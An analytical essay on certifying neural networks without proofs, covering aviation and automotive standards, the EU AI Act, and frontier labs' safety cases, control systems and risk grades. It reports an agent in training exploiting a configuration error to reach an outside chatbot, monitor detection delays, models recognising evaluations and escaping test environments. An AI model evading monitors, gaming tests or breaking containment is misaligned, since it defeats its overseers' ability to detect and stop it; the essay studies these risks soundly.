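The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has set out its expectations in concept papers. The second issue, from March 2024, covers systems that assist a person or work alongside one. EASA expects applicants to verify the trained model's stability across its whole operating domain and its "robustness … in adverse conditions". The objectives don't prescribe a method, so applicants can meet them with a proof or with testing.

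When this evidence is not enough, the same paper has applicants decide whether the remaining risk calls for "an additional dedicated layer of protection". One of EASA's examples, which it calls a safety net, is to monitor the network's output and hand over to a traditional backup system. Damour and colleagues built almost exactly this for ACAS Xu. EASA's paper doesn't mention timeouts in this context, but a timeout on an important property would be a natural reason to add the extra layer. Deploying with a monitor and a fallback is the closest thing to a rule for unknowns in the aviation texts.

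EASA reports that it already applies concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, although the papers are not law. Special conditions are requirements for a single product whose new features the ordinary rules don't cover.

EASA has also tried formal verification on a realistic network. In the ForMuLA report of April 2023, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace studied a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last from its sensor readings. They examined two kinds of property:

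- stability, meaning that a small change in the readings changes the estimate only slightly;
- monotonicity, meaning that the estimate never rises when the signs of damage increase.

Both are easy to write as inequalities, so they suit a verifier. Neither shows that the estimate is right, since a network that always predicts 500 hours would pass both. An "unknown" is also easy to handle here because an airline can go back to inspecting the bearing at fixed intervals, but there is no such simple alternative for a network that steers the aircraft.

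EASA has begun to turn its concept papers into rules. It published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and acceptable ways to comply. According to *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the public had three months to comment, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026. Neither proposal is binding until EASA adopts it.

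EASA doesn't mention formal proof in its summary. It expects the new rules to "maintain the current level of safety", which suggests comparing a network with the system it would replace. By that standard, an unproved network could be acceptable if tests and a backup together make it as safe as today's equipment.

### Cars and the general robustness standard

ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in August 2023, is the international standard most directly about neural network verification. It describes how to use formal methods to assess a network's robustness. One property it covers, stability, corresponds to local robustness. The standard sets no pass mark, so two companies could both follow it and have timeouts on 1 percent and 14 percent of their queries, respectively. Whoever relies on the results has to decide whether either figure is acceptable. ISO has also been preparing a companion part on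 statistical methods, so its standards are likely to support both formal and statistical evidence.

For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, includes among the risks it addresses those from "output insufficiencies" of AI components, such as a camera network that misses a pedestrian. The manufacturer has to build an assurance argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and can combine several types of evidence, so a missing proof weakens the argument but does not automatically defeat it. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a provisional document that lasts three years and that ISO can renew once. ISO therefore has until about the end of 2027 to renew it, replace it with a full standard or withdraw it.

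The car industry has never required proofs for ordinary software either. ISO 26262, its main safety standard, grades methods by how strongly it recommends them, and formal verification of individual software units gets only the middle grade ("recommended"), even at the two highest risk levels. It would be odd to require a proof for a neural network, where proofs are harder to get, but not for a braking program of a few hundred lines. The argument for doing so is that people can read and review the braking program.

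### The EU AI Act

Articles 9 and 15 of the AI Act apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. Neither mentions formal verification, so they don't cover inconclusive results, but they contain elements of two of the deployment rules.

Article 9, on risk management, requires developers to test a system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" before putting it on the market, and the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". This is the rule of accepting statistical evidence. Because the thresholds must be "prior defined", developers cannot choose them after seeing the results.

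Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A developer may achieve robustness through redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans", which corresponds to the rule of monitoring the system and falling back. The article also calls for measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. Article 9's probabilistic thresholds aren't enough to protect against these examples, because attackers don't choose their inputs at random.

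A developer whose verifier times out on a safety property could therefore comply by treating the timeout as a remaining risk, estimating how often violations occur and adding a backup. Neither article would require the developer to report the timeout as a failure.

Articles 9 and 15 don't apply directly to aircraft and cars. The authorities for those sectors have to take the requirements into account when they write their own rules, which is why EASA presents its 2025 proposal as a response to the Act. The Act's requirements were originally due to apply in August 2026 for most high-risk systems and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so developers should check which date now applies to them.

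### OpenAI's staged reviews

Companies that train frontier models, the most capable language models, are in a different position from an avionics manufacturer. Verifiers can handle parts of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. Even a verifier that could handle a model of any size could not check that a model "does not help to build a weapon" or "does not deceive its users", because nobody has written these properties as a set of inequalities.

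OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes what the company relies on instead of a proof. The most detailed account is an article in the Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A model passes through three stages, with a safety review of the model and its safeguards between stages. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

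| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment without internet access | Containment and monitoring | Monitor and fallback |
| Internal use | The internet, company messages and source code | Alignment tests, misuse filters, monitoring | Test evidence plus a monitor |
| Public release | Customers' data and tools | Alignment tests, misuse filters, later investigation | Test evidence plus a monitor |

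The research stage resembles the Simplex architecture. OpenAI states that the science is not yet good enough for it to rely on alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm, so the safety argument mostly concerns the systems that contain the model. The fallback is to stop the job, which is safer than stopping a car on a motorway. A central system called Control Room can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. If Control Room fails, the model's output also stops.

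In September 2026, an agent in training exploited a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to look into it three minutes later, but the job ran for two and a half hours before it was stopped. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It now stops a job automatically when the monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. The 35 seconds start only with the order to stop, so the length of access still depends mostly on how quickly the monitor detects it. If detection took 15 minutes, the model would have almost 16 minutes of access.

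Internal use is a much riskier step, because the model can now affect the systems OpenAI uses to build and run its products. Before this step, OpenAI tests whether the model evades security restrictions, and replays records of real programming sessions to see how the model behaves. Public release adds more tests, including outside tests for the most capable models, and a review of the alarms the monitor raised during internal use.

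### Safety cases

OpenAI wants to base these reviews on safety cases, which it defines as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk". In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), the company argues that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

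The guidelines include several checks on the argument itself. They are described by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site:

1. The training team writes the safety case, which covers alignment training, containment and monitoring.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in it and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
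3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. During training, a high-priority alert must get a response within a fixed time. If nobody acknowledges it, the run pauses automatically.
5. If a new problem could invalidate the case, such as a security hole, a plan for pausing every affected run takes effect.

This is formally default deny, because training may not continue without an approved case. But the case can consist of test results and judgement, so in practice OpenAI accepts evidence short of proof. The automatic pause applies default deny more strictly. An unanswered alert is like an "unknown" verdict because nobody has established whether it is a false alarm or a real problem, and the run stops anyway. This is practical because a pause loses a few hours of computing and the team can resume once someone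 has checked.

OpenAI was still introducing these practices when it published them. Their value also depends on whether staff feel free to object. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026, one of whom had co-led its safety cases program. Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is their own account, and they acknowledge that others are circulating. If they are right, the dissent report is the part of the process most likely to suffer.

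Outside assessors could make up for some of this. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and monitoring. The arrangement has rules for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

### Thresholds that move

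Laboratories also use capability thresholds, which trigger stronger safeguards when a model becomes able to cause a certain kind of harm. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't deploy a model with "High" capability until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". An internal advisory group recommends the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation.

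A laboratory can decide to release a model even after it crosses a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported in September 2026 that its Astra model was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI responded by strengthening the safeguards for the release.

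The company had also revised the framework shortly before. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company considered the original version, mostly written in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. Revising an outdated rule is reasonable, but a developer that can rewrite the criteria while its next model is in training has more freedom than it would have under Article 9's "prior defined" thresholds.

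Law is starting to limit that freedom a little. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to show how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code commits its signatories to proceed only if they find a model's systemic risks acceptable. This is again a default-deny rule, with a judgement about risk in place of a proof.

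### Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released one model under two names on 9 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations in those fields can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The split resembles refusing one function of a system instead of the whole system.

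Anthropic rated the risk that the model would act harmfully of its own accord in high-stakes settings as low. The assessment updates a longer argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which consists of claims with a verbal grade for each. These are some of the claims in that report, which covers earlier models:

| Claim | Grade |
|---|---|
| The models have strong hidden capabilities | unlikely |
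| They have severe misalignment in all contexts that Anthropic doesn't know about | very unlikely |
| – judging by experience with earlier models | unlikely |
| – judging by experiments with deliberately adversarial training | somewhat unlikely |
| – judging by how these models were trained | somewhat unlikely |
| – judging by the alignment assessment | unlikely |
| If such misalignment existed, safeguards would prevent a catastrophe | somewhat likely |

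The overall grade of "very unlikely" is stronger than any of the four grades that support it. That can be correct if the four lines of evidence are independent. For example, if each one cut the odds of hidden misalignment to a third, all four would cut them to 1/81 of their original value. But if the same flaw could undermine all four, together they might provide little more evidence than one. Butler and Finelli raised this objection to multiplying the failure rates of separate programs. It applies here too, because experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment both rely on watching how models behave.

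Another claim in the report is that "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that Anthropic has thought of the important ways things could go wrong. Every other claim depends on this one, and no test of the model can confirm it.

The grades do change with the evidence. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version raised the risk grade from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. But "low" has no fixed probability, so an outsider can't use it to compare expected loss and benefit. Anthropic's approach is thus closest to the rule of accepting statistical evidence, but it lacks the statistical bound that would make the evidence easy to check.

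Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a detailed commentary on the November assessment, calling the decisions about thresholds "ultimately … a function of vibes". In this account, Anthropic gathers data, sees that the numbers have risen, and then decides whether a threshold has been crossed. For biology, it is unclear what higher number would have changed the decision. Mowshowitz still tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk is low and thinks the process usually leads to good decisions, but disagrees with Anthropic's conclusion about automated AI research.

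Part of the evidence came from METR (2026), an outside evaluator that assessed the model before release and considered it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR was not paid and wrote the first draft of its summary, but Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. An aviation authority would not normally let an applicant edit its findings.

### Models that recognise a test

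Test results are useful only if a model behaves in tests as it does in use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports a test in which, in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

Suppose a model behaves well in each of 2,995 tests. If every test is representative, the developer can claim with 95 percent confidence that the model misbehaves on at most one input in 1,000. But if the model suspects it is being tested in 96 percent of them, only about 120 tests show how it behaves when it doesn't. Those 120 tests support an upper limit of about 2.5 percent, which is 25 times as high.

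This calculation makes the worst-case assumption that good behaviour is no evidence at all when the model suspects a test, although a model may behave well for the same reasons whether or not it does. But a model can also suspect a test without writing this down, and the 120 tests that raised no suspicion may not resemble real use. More tests of the same kind wouldn't resolve these doubts, just as more computation doesn't tighten a loose bound when the verifier's method is what makes it loose.

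Evaluation awareness also makes improvements hard to interpret. Suppose a new model breaks out of its test environment in 5 percent of scenarios, compared with 40 percent for its predecessor, but also more often treats a scenario as a possible test. The drop may reflect better alignment, better recognition of tests, or both, and the two percentages aren't enough to tell which. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

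Developers can respond by making tests more realistic, as OpenAI does when it replays real programming sessions. They can also collect evidence from actual use, where a model that suspects it is being tested is wrong. This second approach needs a monitor to detect misbehavior, commonly another language model that reads the first one's actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

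A proof would not have this weakness, because it would hold whether or not the model suspected a test.

### The dispute over requiring proofs

The best-known proposal for proofs is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues published in 2024. One of the co-authors is Clark Barrett, who also helped develop Reluplex. A guaranteed safe system in their sense has three parts:

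- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The specification corresponds to the property in a verification query, and the world model connects the network's outputs to their consequences. The guarantee may be probabilistic, such as an upper limit on the chance of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't give enough assurance for very capable systems, partly because tests can't cover every situation and partly because such a system might behave differently when tested.

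Under the proposal, an unverified model can suggest a plan or a program, and the verifier can check it before anyone acts on it, so nobody has to verify a language model's billions of weights. For instance, a language model could write an eBPF program, and the Linux kernel would load it only with a proof of safety. If the verifier returned "unknown", the kernel would reject that program, and the model could try again.

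Andrew Dickson criticised this line of research in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, also from 2024. Dickson mainly argues that a proof is about symbols, whereas the threats that matter happen in the physical world. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules that a verifier could use. Even if they did, someone would have to measure the starting conditions accurately enough for the proof to apply. A verifier might prove that a laboratory machine makes only the DNA sequences on an approved list, but proving that a new sequence is harmless would take a model of the human body that nobody has. Dickson concludes that strong guarantees against major AI threats are unlikely in the near term.

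Nora Ammann, another co-author of the proposal, answered such critics in January 2025 in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She accepts that every guarantee is relative to a model of the world and does not claim certainty, but argues that the approach can give much better assurance than testing. An explicit world model also lets outsiders see which assumptions the safety claim rests on and challenge them.

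Dickson's objection is correct about proofs, but it also applies to the alternatives. Anthropic's claim that its threat modelling is sufficient has the same gap between the analysis and the world, and no program can check it because it is written in ordinary language. The objection is a good reason not to call a system "guaranteed safe" without stating the assumptions, but a weaker reason to prefer a safety case built on tests.

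Progress since 2024 has removed one practical obstacle, the years of expert work that formal proofs used to take. Anthropic reports that its newest models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. If AI systems can write proofs quickly and a small trusted program can check them, more AI-written software could come with a proof. The complexity results still apply, so some queries will remain too hard to settle, and software still can't be proved correct without a specification.

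A regulator who demanded proofs for whole language models today would in effect ban them, because nobody can state the property to prove, let alone prove it. The demand is more reasonable for particular actions whose safety conditions lie entirely inside a computer, such as loading code into a kernel or changing who may read a file. The property to prove is precise for these actions, and refusing an unproved one usually does little harm.
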